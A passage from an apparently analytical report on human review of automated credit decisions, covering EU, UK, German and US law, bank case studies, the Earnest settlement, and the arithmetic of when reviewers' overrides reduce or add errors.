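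German regulators have fined financial companies for poor explanations. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) announced a fine of €492,000 against a company that had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. When they asked why, its answers were too general for them to understand the refusals. The regulator had reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated. The company accepted it and worked out clearer wording for future refusals with the regulator. HmbBfDI's annual report explained that applicants can ask a person to reconsider, and argue their case, only once they know which factors were decisive.

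In a similar case, Berlin's data protection commissioner had fined a bank €300,000 for not being transparent about its automated refusal of a credit card application, according to BlnBDI's press release *Computer sagt Nein* ("Computer says no", 2023). Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank and reports that the customer had a good credit history and a high income. The database lists the right to human intervention among the provisions involved.

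In both German cases, software rejected the applicants without human involvement, so neither regulator had to decide whether a reviewer had done enough. Poor explanations are also much easier to prove than token reviews. A regulator can read the letter the bank sent, but to show that a reviewer was not really deciding, it would need evidence from inside the bank about working time, authority and habits.

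### The Consumer Credit Directive: review whenever a computer is involved

A newer EU law makes it less important whether a decision was solely automated. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Under Article 18(8), the consumer can:

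- obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- put her own point of view to the lender;
- ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

The lender must tell her about this right. If it refuses her application, Article 18(9) also requires it to tell her without delay and, where applicable, to explain that the assessment was automated, that she has a right to human assessment and how she can contest the decision.

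If a loan officer spends an hour on the applicant's file and refuses her partly because of her score, the bank can argue that Article 22 does not apply because a person made the decision. Under the directive, she can still ask for an explanation and a review, however thorough the officer was, because a computer calculated the score.

The review must cover the assessment as well as the decision, so an employee must do more than confirm that a score of 652 is below the cutoff of 660. But Article 18 does not require the reviewer to have particular training, authority or independence from the first decision, and it sets no deadline for the review. A bank could therefore still offer a token review, and national law or the courts would have to determine whether that was enough.

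Other parts of Article 18 limit what a reviewer can do for her. The lender may grant the loan only if the assessment indicates that she is likely to meet her obligations, so a reviewer cannot approve her out of sympathy. The lender also cannot later cancel the loan because the assessment was done incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. This may make reviewers more cautious about approving someone the model rejected.

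The ban on using sensitive data could be an even bigger obstacle. The information in the assessment must not include special categories of data, such as health data, and Article 18 contains no exception for information that an applicant volunteers. Our applicant's best evidence is an insurer's letter about a hospital bill, which arguably reveals something about her health. She has a right to put her point of view, but a careful bank might hesitate to use the fact that explains her late payments.

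The directive also covers more loans than its predecessor, which applied to credit between €200 and €75,000, according to the Library of Congress (2023). But consumers get these rights through national laws. Member states had to adopt these laws by November 20, 2025, and apply them from November 20, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225*. France adopted an ordinance in September 2025. Article 18 doesn't specify the quality or timing of the review, so applicants in different countries may get rather different reviews.

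### The AI Act: who may oversee a credit model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias.

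Under the EU's AI Act, a bank that uses a credit model must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements overlap with the guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, but the act does not require a person to approve each refusal. A bank might satisfy the act by having staff who monitor the model's results and can stop it, even if refused applicants never deal with them.

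A reviewer who has passed a training course on automation bias can still accept a wrong recommendation. The European Commission's experiment on oversight tests whether reviewers catch biased recommendations. The duties for credit scoring were due to apply in August 2026, but the amendments that became law in July postponed them to December 2, 2027.

### The United Kingdom: meaningful involvement

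Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but Parliament replaced it with new provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which have been in force since February 2026. Under the act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so the more a refusal depends on the score, the harder it is for the bank to show that its employee was meaningfully involved. The government can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

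The British test resembles the European one, but a lender that fails it faces fewer restrictions. The act keeps a general restriction only for significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. For other credit decisions, the lender no longer has to meet an Article 22 exception, but it must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

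A British bank therefore has little reason to have a token reviewer check every refusal. It can refuse applicants automatically and pay a person to review only the refusals that applicants contest, which is cheaper.

The act does not specify whether a bureau makes a decision when it produces a score. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it. A British bureau can still argue that its customers make the decisions.

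## How lenders carry out human review

Lenders employed people who could overrule a credit model long before legislators required human review. These reviewers see only some applications, and each lender's own rules determine which.

### How many decisions are automatic

The latest British figures come from a survey of AI in finance that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October 2026. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI. Most have also deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, but only 2% have given them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% use or plan to use agents for tasks such as approving customer outcomes. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings come from the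 105 firms that answered the full survey, so the 2% is probably two firms.

These percentages count firms, so they don't measure the share of loan applications decided by computer. A bank whose agent approved every credit card would count once, as would a bank whose agent only wrote software. The survey may also miss much automated lending, because a rule that refuses everyone who scores below 660 needs no AI. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that about 2% of the AI uses in the 2024 edition made decisions with full autonomy and another 55% involved some automated decision-making, but those uses came from every part of finance, not just lending.

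The evidence on particular products is less precise. According to the OCC handbook, lenders automatically approve or refuse most applications for unsecured loans, such as credit cards and personal loans. In Germany, bank employees told researchers that loans above about €1 million involve more people than smaller ones, and a financial researcher said that a loan officer's personal impression matters more in property loans than in consumer loans.

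### The traffic light in German banks

Those German interviews come from a case study by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examined how banks decide on consumer loans of up to about €1 million, drawing on 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT, and the others included debt advisers, lawyers, and staff of SCHUFA and the German financial regulator, BaFin. The researchers relied on the interviews, not on loan files. A longer report for the industry, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), warns that the researchers saw only a small part of a complex business and that some banks may work differently.

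In the process they describe, a computer combines the bank's own data on the applicant's income, spending and account history with an outside score, usually from SCHUFA. It then applies rules that the bank's managers have set, and shows the result as a traffic light:

- Green means that front-desk staff should approve the loan, and they almost always do.
- Red means that they should refuse it. Someone more senior looks again only if the front-desk employee flags the case as an exception or the customer expressly asks.
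- Yellow means that the system has no clear answer. The front-desk employee can add a recommendation, but a risk analyst makes the decision.

Front-desk staff have practically no discretion over green and red cases. The screen shows the score only if they look it up, and the interviewees said that few do. An employee who sees a red light may therefore not know whether the applicant missed the cutoff by five points or by 150. Under the European guidelines on Article 22, passing on such a refusal would probably not count as human involvement.

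The applicant who scored 652 would probably get a yellow light, and an analyst would read her explanation of the late payments. The victim of a mixed-up file would get a red light. The employee across the desk could flag that case, but would first need a reason to suspect a mistake.

A bank could narrow this gap by referring cases for reasons other than the score. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm that the FCA praised for keeping a live list of signs that a customer using a chatbot may be vulnerable and need a human adviser. A lender could keep a similar list of signs that an applicant's file contains errors, such as an address in the bureau's records where the applicant has never lived.

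### What the analyst does

The analyst sees the automated rating along with everything else the bank knows about the customer, and can depart from the rating. A credit risk expert told the researchers that an analyst might approve someone with a poor rating because other facts make the rating less worrying, or refuse someone with a good rating because of other concerns.

Züger and colleagues report that analysts usually decide one or two cases a day. If they do nothing else, each case takes at least four hours, whereas the Austrian data protection authority assumed 30 minutes for a manual credit check. Banks probably don't spend this long on small loans. If an analyst costs the bank €400 a day, each case costs €200 to €400, which could use up much of the profit on a €10,000 loan. The figure of one or two cases a day may mainly reflect larger loans, or banks that refer very few cases to analysts.

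It does show that a careful review can be slow, and that a bank can do one only if it selects which cases to review. A bank that refuses 100 applicants a day would need 50 to 100 analysts to review every refusal this carefully. Under a law like Virginia's bill, which required a person to approve every refusal, the bank would almost certainly give each applicant much less attention.

### Cases that do not fit the form

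In these interviews, the best argument for human review is that some applicants have circumstances the system cannot record. One man, whose pension would start in ten months, had accepted a severance payment that was easily enough to live on until then. The system recorded only that he had no income, so it would have recommended a refusal. In another case, parents on parental leave got a mortgage because an employee found their situation understandable and told the adviser to process everything by hand.

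Online applicants often cannot mention the pension because the form has no free text field, and they may have nobody to ask. They can also make mistakes that front-desk staff would have caught, and interviewees named input errors as a common obstacle to getting a loan.

Staff can also use their discretion against a customer. An adviser described proposing a business that looked sound to him, which the credit department rejected because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. The financial researcher recalled a bank's representative saying at a conference that the bank would refuse even a consumer loan that looked good on paper if the employee had a bad gut feeling. Some applicants will have hidden problems that an experienced employee notices, but others will just remind the employee of someone who didn't pay.

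According to the German report, the parental leave, severance and sector examples all come from René Stephan, who advises business customers at HypoVereinsbank. *Crediting Humans* attributes the first to an "internal banking expert" and the other two to a "business customer advisor". One of the examples concerns a mortgage and another a company. They show what can happen in a German bank, but not how often it happens to people who apply for personal loans.

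HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls human expertise indispensable, but the interviews show only that the current systems miss some facts that matter. They do not show that staff make better decisions overall, because the researchers did not compare repayment. Züger and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with full automation was beyond their study. Some of the gaps could also be fixed more simply. If the bank added a field for future income with a fixed start date, the man with the severance payment might not need an analyst.

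Debt advisers had the opposite complaint, that banks sometimes lend to people who cannot afford to repay. One had seen application forms that made the household's finances look so much better than they were that a closer look would have ruled out the loan. In the traffic light system, such an applicant could get a green light without an analyst seeing the file.

### Pay, blame and misunderstanding

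An analyst's decision also depends on what the bank rewards. Züger and colleagues expect analysts to take more risks if their bonus or promotion depends on loan volume, and to be more cautious if it depends on the accuracy of their forecasts. If a bank blames analysts for defaults on loans they approved, refusing is safer for them because the bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. An analyst who must also justify each departure from the system then has two reasons to agree with a negative rating. These effects are plausible, but the study did not measure them.

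Some employees misunderstood the system they worked with. Managers explained that it applied fixed rules, but staff who used it every day called it AI. Stephan said he was not sure whether it was really AI, but that it probably was. A fixed rule repeats a mistake until someone rewrites it, but an employee who believes the system learns from experience might assume it already allows for people between severance and pension, and so not flag the case.

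Awareness of discrimination varied too. Some bank employees openly discussed problems such as age discrimination. Other experts said the partly automated process was free of discrimination, and people who believe that have little reason to look for it.

One expert also thought that supervisors increasingly preferred automated processes to human discretion. If so, banks face conflicting demands, because legislators want more human judgement. A bank may have to give its reviewers real authority and also show that they use it consistently.

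### When the applicant asks

In the German banks, a customer who gets a red light can get the decision reviewed by asking. This is close to the right in the EU's new consumer credit directive, but it helps only customers who know they can ask and have grounds to challenge the decision. The interviewees said that banks differed greatly in how much they told customers about the reasons for a refusal. Some routinely named the decisive criteria, but only when the customer asked.

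Interviews with 19 experts cannot show how often customers ask for human review or how often they succeed. The new rights in the directive and in Colorado's act are too recent for figures to exist.

When lenders do publish figures, readers need both the share of refused applicants who ask for a review and the share of reviews that change the result. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people, 300 ask for a review and 90 of them get the loan. The bank could truthfully say that 30% of reviews succeed, even though review changed only 0.9% of its refusals. The 30% also wouldn't mean that the bank had wrongly refused 30% of the people who never asked, because applicants with a misread file or a good explanation are more likely to ask than those who know they have missed payments.

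### Earnest: discretion without records

A Massachusetts settlement gives a less favorable picture of human discretion, based on a lender's internal documents. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced that Earnest Operations, a student loan company, would pay $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The official settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains the allegations. Earnest denies them and settled to avoid litigation, so no court has tested them.

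Earnest's models produced a score that recommended whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate. Officially, only a senior credit officer or a credit committee could allow an exception, but according to the attorney general, ordinary underwriters could override both the decision and the interest rate until 2018. Earnest gave underwriters a five-page list of factors to consider, but it had no written policy on how to balance them or how to make exceptions, and no practice for recording exceptions.

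An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, on the theory that the job predicts a high income. A single adjustment could move an application across the approval threshold. The attorney general alleges that some applicants with similar finances got different results. In internal messages, employees worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments and discussed individual underwriters' biases.

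Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the attorney general says penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also used a separate rule to automatically refuse anyone without at least a green card. It allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact, and it did not test its underwriters' decisions for fair lending problems.

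The settlement also alleges that employees selected the variables for Earnest's refinancing model without firm procedures for checking whether those variables predicted default. Earnest then allegedly designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. If so, a reviewer who shared her colleagues' habits would have found the new model's recommendations sensible, because it was designed to replicate decisions like hers.

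Even the reasons that Earnest gave to refused applicants were unreliable. Underwriters had to choose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu that left out some of the real ones. If the college's default rate had hurt an applicant's score but was not on the menu, the underwriter would choose something else. When software generated the reasons, it sometimes failed to find a specific one. An employee then had to work out the reason without being able to see how the model had reached its decision.

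The settlement still allows overrides and does not require human review of each refusal. Earnest must train its underwriters in fair lending law, assess their decisions every year, and control overrides of scores and prices. It must document every discretionary decision and keep the record for at least four years. It must also test its models and automatic refusal rules every year, and stop using the college default rate and the green card rule.

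### How a lender can track overrides

Bank examiners have long used the low-side and high-side override rates in the OCC handbook to see how often staff depart from the score. To judge whether staff had good reasons, the bank also needs the reason for each override, the borrower's later repayment record and a comparison between groups. Earnest must now keep account records that include the model's prediction, how the company used it, the decision, the price and any later default. These records would support much of this analysis.

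Suppose that 2,000 applicants score below a bank's cutoff and reviewers approve 80 of them, a low-side rate of 4%. Eight of the 80 later default. Among borrowers who scored just above the cutoff, 5% default, so the bank would have expected four defaults among the 80. The reviewers may be choosing badly, or the difference may be luck. Even if the 80 were as safe as the borrowers just above the cutoff, eight or more would default about one time in 20.

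Reason codes can help the bank see which kinds of override lead to more defaults. Perhaps reviewers approved 50 of the 80 because of a one-off medical bill, and only two of those defaulted. The other 30 were coded "other", and six defaulted. The bank might then keep allowing overrides for medical bills and require a second signature for the rest. But this works only if reviewers record their real reasons, and a menu that lacks some of those reasons, as Earnest's did, would make the analysis worthless.

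The bank should also check who gets the exceptions. If half of the 2,000 were men and half were women, and reviewers approved 60 men and 20 women, men were three times as likely to benefit. More of the men may have scored 655 and more of the women 600, so the bank should compare men and women with similar scores. If the gap remains, it should look at what happened before the override, because reviewers may have asked the men to explain their late payments and refused the women without asking. Outside mortgages, however, most US lenders would have to estimate applicants' sex or race to make this comparison.

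High-side overrides leave no repayment record, so the bank needs another way to check them, such as giving a sample of the files to a second analyst who does not know what the first decided. If the two often disagree, the result depends too much on who reads the file. If they agree, they may both be right, or the same past default in the borrower's sector may have influenced them both.

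## When a reviewer improves on the model: the arithmetic and the arguments

A lender that keeps good records of its overrides still needs a standard for judging them. A reviewer can correct the model's mistakes, but she can also overturn its correct decisions. Review reduces errors only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces.

### The basic condition

Three rates determine the result:

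- e, the model's error rate;
- d, the share of the model's errors that the reviewer corrects;
- f, the share of the model's correct decisions that the reviewer spoils.

Suppose the model gets a share e of decisions wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share d of those errors but makes a share f of the model's correct decisions wrong. As a share of all decisions, the reviewer corrects e × d and makes (1 − e) × f wrong. Review therefore reduces errors only if d/f is greater than (1 − e)/e.

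Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Review then reduces errors only if d/f, the rate at which the reviewer overturns wrong decisions divided by the rate at which she overturns right ones, is above 9. If she overturns 40% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, she corrects 400 errors but adds 450. The total rises to 1,050, even though she is eight times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If she overturns only 2% of the right decisions, she adds 180 errors and the total falls to 780.

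A better model is harder to improve. If the model gets only 2% of decisions wrong, the required ratio rises to 49. The reviewer who catches 40% of errors and spoils 2% of correct decisions now corrects 80 decisions and spoils 196, so the errors rise from 200 to 316. To reduce errors, she would have to spoil fewer than about one in 120 correct decisions. So when a bank buys a better model, reviewers who used to reduce errors can start to increase them, even if they review exactly as they did before.

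Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, apply the same arithmetic to language models that solve maths problems. Overriding answers raises accuracy only if it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. People can fall far short of this. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI adviser was right in 75% of trials, so to improve on it participants had to override its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they overrode its right ones. In one version they overrode 44% of its wrong answers and 32% of its right ones, a ratio of about 1.4.

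A reviewer may overturn a correct approval because he, like most people, gives small risks too much weight. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, give the example of a loan manager who acts as if an 80% chance of repayment were 67%. By the same formula, he would treat a 5% risk of default as 19%, and refuse many good borrowers. Xu and Dean show that the model could correct for this by reporting 94% when its actual estimate is 80%. But Colorado's definition of meaningful review requires the reviewer to understand the model's output, which he can hardly do if the numbers have been altered.

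### Suspicion and evidence

Telling reviewers to be more critical does not solve the problem. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, the task of telling a real signal from noise. In those terms, d is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious usually raises both.

Suppose one reviewer overrides the model whenever something looks odd, correcting 60% of its errors but spoiling 10% of its correct decisions. A stricter reviewer overrides only with supporting documents, correcting 25% of errors and spoiling 1% of correct decisions. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, then over 10,000 decisions the first reviewer corrects 600 and spoils 900, while the stricter one corrects 250 and spoils 90. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, even the stricter reviewer makes the results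 worse, correcting 50 decisions and spoiling 98.

Reviewers need better evidence, or more time to read it, to catch more errors without raising more false alarms. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), overseers can miss problems because of badly designed screens, too little time, or gaps in attention, motivation or training. A reviewer with 18 seconds per file faces most of these obstacles.

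A bank can also demand stronger grounds for an override. Ma and Zhang tested a similar rule by having a model write eight programs to check its own answer. When they raised the number of programs that had to agree on a different answer from five to six, new errors fell from 0.67 per 100 questions to none, while corrections fell only from 2.81 to 2.59. With some other methods, a stricter rule mostly just reduced the number of overrides, and the strictest setting left so few that their reliability was hard to judge. Requiring a second signature could likewise reduce the number of overrides without improving them, so a bank that does this should check whether its overrides have improved.

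A bank cannot calculate d and f from ordinary lending records, because it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. For factual errors, it can estimate them by planting test files in the reviewer's queue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong, and a bank could also use such cases as a test. If the bank adds 300 correct files, a reviewer who spoils 2% of correct decisions will spoil about six, and one who spoils 5% will spoil about 15. At five minutes a file, the test takes 25 hours. It does not measure how well the reviewer predicts repayment.

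### Which files to review

So far, we have assumed that the reviewer is equally good at every file. In practice she will do better on some than on others, and review can make use of this. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out when a person and an algorithm can together beat either one alone. They divided cases into types and assumed that the combined error on each type lies between the person's error (h) and the algorithm's (a). If the person's judgement gets weight w, the combined error is a + w × (h − a). The pair beats the algorithm only if w × (h − a) is negative on average, so the person's judgement has to get the most weight where it is better than the algorithm's.

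The person and the algorithm together therefore cannot beat the algorithm alone if it is at least as good as the person on every type of case. They also cannot beat both the person alone and the algorithm alone if the person gives the algorithm the same weight every time.

Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for doctors who grade the severity of a disease. The doctors alone are off by 0.75 grades on average, and the algorithm by 0.5. If the doctors rely on themselves for the half of the records where the algorithm is better, the pair is off by 0.79, worse than either alone. If they rely on themselves mainly for the other half, the pair is off by 0.53. To beat the algorithm alone, the doctors and the algorithm must also differ more in their strengths. In the final example, the doctors are much better on one half and much worse on the other, and the pair is off by 0.45.

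In lending, reviewers probably help most with unusual files. Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 files contain a warning sign, such as an address where the applicant has never lived, and the model is wrong about half of them. For these files, the required ratio of catch rate to spoil rate is only 1. A reviewer who catches 40% of the model's errors and spoils 5% of its correct decisions corrects 80 files and spoils 10, so errors fall by 70. In the other 9,600 files she would correct 320 and spoil 440, adding 120 errors. The bank therefore makes fewer errors if she reads only the 400 files with a warning sign than if she reads all 10,000.

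### Different costs, and reviews of refusals only

These calculations weight false approvals and false rejections equally, but lenders do not. Suppose a false approval costs the bank $4,000 in unpaid debt and a false rejection costs it $400 in lost profit. Of the 10,000 applicants, the model approves 9,000, of whom 500 default, and rejects 1,000, of whom 500 would have repaid, so it makes 1,000 errors, as before. The reviewer again corrects 40% of the model's errors and reverses 5% of its correct decisions.

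| Files reviewed | Corrected | Spoiled | Change in errors | Change in the bank's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 400 | 450 | +50 | −$610,000 |
| 9,000 approvals | 200 | 425 | +225 | −$630,000 |
| 1,000 refusals | 200 | 25 | −175 | +$20,000 |

If the reviewer sees only refusals, as under Virginia's failed bill, errors fall by 175. Half of the refusals are wrong, so the required ratio is 1, compared with 17 for the approvals. But every error she introduces is a bad loan. The 200 good borrowers she approves bring in $80,000, and the 25 bad ones cost $100,000. Even before the reviewer's pay is counted, reviewing refusals makes money only if a false approval costs less than eight times as much as a false rejection.

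Reviewing approvals has the opposite effect. It saves the bank a lot of money because the reviewer stops 200 defaults, but 425 people who would have repaid lose their loans. A bank and a legislature can therefore disagree about whether the same reviewer is useful. Mistakes also harm applicants, who may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate if wrongly refused, or end up with a debt they cannot pay if wrongly approved.

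Counting errors is particularly misleading near the cutoff. Suppose that ten of every 100 applicants who score 652 would default. Approving all 100 instead of refusing them would cut the bank's errors from 90 to ten, but the bank would lose $40,000 on the defaulters and earn only $36,000 on the others. The reviewer is useful here only if she can tell good borrowers from bad ones. With the same d and f as before, she would approve an average of 36 good borrowers and 0.5 bad ones, a gain of about $124 per file reviewed. That would cover the cost of a half-hour check, but probably not of a review by the German analysts who decide one or two cases a day.

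### What review does to a gap between groups

Whether review reduces bias depends on whose wrongful refusals the reviewers overturn. Suppose the 1,000 refusals come from two groups with the same number of applicants who would repay. The model wrongly refuses 200 people in Group A and 300 in Group B, a gap of 100. If reviewers overturn 30% of the wrongful refusals in each group, 140 and 210 remain and the gap falls to 70, although Group B still has 1.5 times as many. If they overturn 30% in Group A but only 10% in Group B, 140 and 270 remain and the gap rises to 130.

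In the second case Group B is still better off than it would be without review, because 30 of its members get loans. A lender that reports only the number of rescues could present this as progress for both groups. Its reviewers would have to rescue at least 20% of Group B to keep the gap from growing, and 53% to close it.

The rescue rates could easily differ. Another of Xu and Dean's examples is a manager who is too lenient with applicants of his own race. They suggest a model could learn this from his past decisions and offset it by recommending lower scores for applicants of that race. But the model would then be scoring people by race, which fair lending law exists to prevent.

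Testing the model for bias does not show what happens once people use it. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, compared an algorithm that decides alone with one that advises a person who has a mistaken belief about a group. Leaving group membership out of the algorithm can reduce disparities when it decides alone, but may have no effect or make them worse when it only advises. Donahue and colleagues give an example in which the person and the algorithm together are more accurate than either alone, but the gap between the types of case they handle best and worst is slightly wider than for either.

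### Maryland's numbers

Maryland's HB 1399 would require review of every evaluation by a credit bureau and of a random 10%. If each review takes five minutes, reviewing 10,000 evaluations a day would take 833 hours, or about 104 reviewers each working eight hours without a break. Reviewing a 10% sample would take about ten. If the model is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewers catch 40% of its errors, the 104 reviewers would make a total of 80 corrections a day, so many of them would make no corrections on an average day.

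The Consumer Data Industry Association, the bureaus' trade group, used far larger numbers. In its letter to legislators, it assumed that a bureau receives a billion pieces of data a month and calculated that reviewing each for one second would take 31.7 years. About 1,160 people could do that in a month of eight-hour days, but a one-second review is worthless. At five minutes each, the bureau would need about 350,000 people. These totals count every incoming item as an "evaluation" and would be much smaller if only credit scores counted. The group also wrote that review was unlikely to reduce errors, but it gave no evidence.

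The bill's error ceiling makes its review requirement hard to justify as a way of catching errors. A model that just meets the 0.5% ceiling makes 50 errors in 10,000 evaluations, so the required ratio is 199. Reviewers who catch 40% of these errors correct 20, but they add more errors than they remove if they spoil more than about one correct evaluation in 500.

Reviewing the random sample is easier to justify. If the bureau uses it only to find faults in the model and does not change individual results, a reviewer's false alarms waste time but do not directly harm any consumer. Suppose a software fault affects one evaluation in 1,000 and reviewers recognise it 40% of the time. If they review 1,000 randomly sampled files a day, they have about a 94% chance of spotting the fault within a week.

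A day's sample is too small to show whether the bureau meets the ceiling. If reviewers find five errors in a day's 1,000 evaluations, the observed rate is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The true error rate could be well below the ceiling or more than twice as high. A month's sample of 30,000 evaluations with 150 errors narrows the interval to 0.42% to 0.59%.

### The reviewer as the standard

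The Maryland General Assembly bill counts every disagreement with a reviewer as the algorithm's error, a flaw that a larger sample would not fix. If the reviewers are wrong in 5% of cases, a perfect model would disagree with them in 5% of cases, which is ten times the ceiling, and the bureau would be in breach. A model that is wrong in 2% of cases, independently of the reviewers, would disagree with them in 6.8%.

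The surest way to pass the bill's test would be to have reviewers who seldom disagree with the algorithm. If they can see its scores and confirm almost all of them without reading the files, the measured error rate approaches zero, however bad the algorithm is. The bill would then reward the token review that European guidelines try to rule out. It also does not say how far apart two scores must be to count as an error, so it is unclear whether an algorithm's 652 and a reviewer's 655 would count.

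A bureau could reduce the problem by having reviewers judge each file before they see the algorithm's result, and then checking both against independent evidence. The loan contract settles a dispute over a car loan, but only later repayment can show whether a prediction was right.

Another option is to use the developer's standard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) says that overseers under the EU act seem to be responsible for checking a system against the accuracy its provider expects, and asks whether the provider's idea of fairness would also bind them. In its example, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which would signal unfairness under the provider's standard, but selecting one more woman would close the gap. An overseer might sensibly wait for more data, and it would then be hard to tell whether she had used her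 judgement or deferred to the system.

### Green's objection to oversight mandates

If reviewers often fail to improve decisions, a law that relies on them may do harm as well as waste money. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that they make flawed algorithms look acceptable. Most research, he says, finds that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect. He argues that the policies nevertheless reassure policymakers and the public, who then stop asking whether an agency should use the algorithm at all. He was writing about governments but thought much of his analysis also applied elsewhere.

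One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they also used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

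Green also argues that oversight shifts blame to people with little power. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The system's suppliers blamed its users. Green thinks the people who chose such a system bear more of the responsibility than the officers who used it. A bank's reviewer could likewise be blamed for the errors of a model that others chose.

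Virginia's House committee and Colorado's legislature both dropped assessments of the model but required human review, which fits Green's warning about false reassurance. Businesses opposed Colorado's assessments anyway, so this does not prove that requiring review led lawmakers to drop the assessments. Maryland's bill combines review with quarterly audits, so requiring review does not have to mean giving up other safeguards.

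Green says that policymakers who do not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. This is less convincing for credit. A bank's model can be more accurate than its staff on most files while the staff still catch its mistakes in the few files with warning signs, because no application form can cover everything that can happen to a borrower.

His proposal would allow such arrangements, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The tests would start with lay volunteers and move on to the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm. The right role for people would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs.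 A well-tested model could decide routine credit card applications almost alone, but an application from the man living on severance pay until his pension starts would need a reviewer with discretion.

For private lenders, a bank supervisor would probably have to take the place of the elected body. Cost is another difficulty. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments, which take a lot of resources. A large bank can afford the experiments, but a small credit union might need to rely on tests of the same software done elsewhere, with different staff and borrowers.

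### Hearing and responsibility

Supporters of review can reply that reducing errors is only one of its purposes, and neither d nor f measures whether an applicant got a hearing. Green himself describes the case for discretion, which is that decisions should respond to a person's circumstances and that people find it dehumanising when an algorithm evaluates them. Donahue and colleagues note that the way someone reaches a decision may matter more than the accuracy of the prediction.

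Responsibility is harder to separate from the quality of the review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which monitors the EU's own institutions, counts oversight as effective only if it has a real, positive effect on outcomes, and it includes accountability among those outcomes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses two conditions that philosophers first proposed for autonomous weapons. The system must respond to human reasons, and each decision must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A clerk who confirms 200 refusals an hour puts a name on each decision, but her review meets neither condition. She has too little time to catch errors, and for the same reason she isn't responsible in any useful sense.

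A hearing also needs a good listener, but it does not need a reviewer for every file. If 30 of the 1,000 refused applicants ask for a hearing, half-hour hearings would take 15 hours of staff time. Having someone approve all 1,000 refusals in advance, at five minutes each, would take about 83 hours and give no applicant a hearing.

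## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors and bias

Unlike a bank's own records, an experiment can measure how well reviewers distinguish a model's mistakes from its correct decisions, because the researchers know the result in every case. The drawback is that participants are paid small sums to make decisions about strangers, often with no information beyond what the model used.

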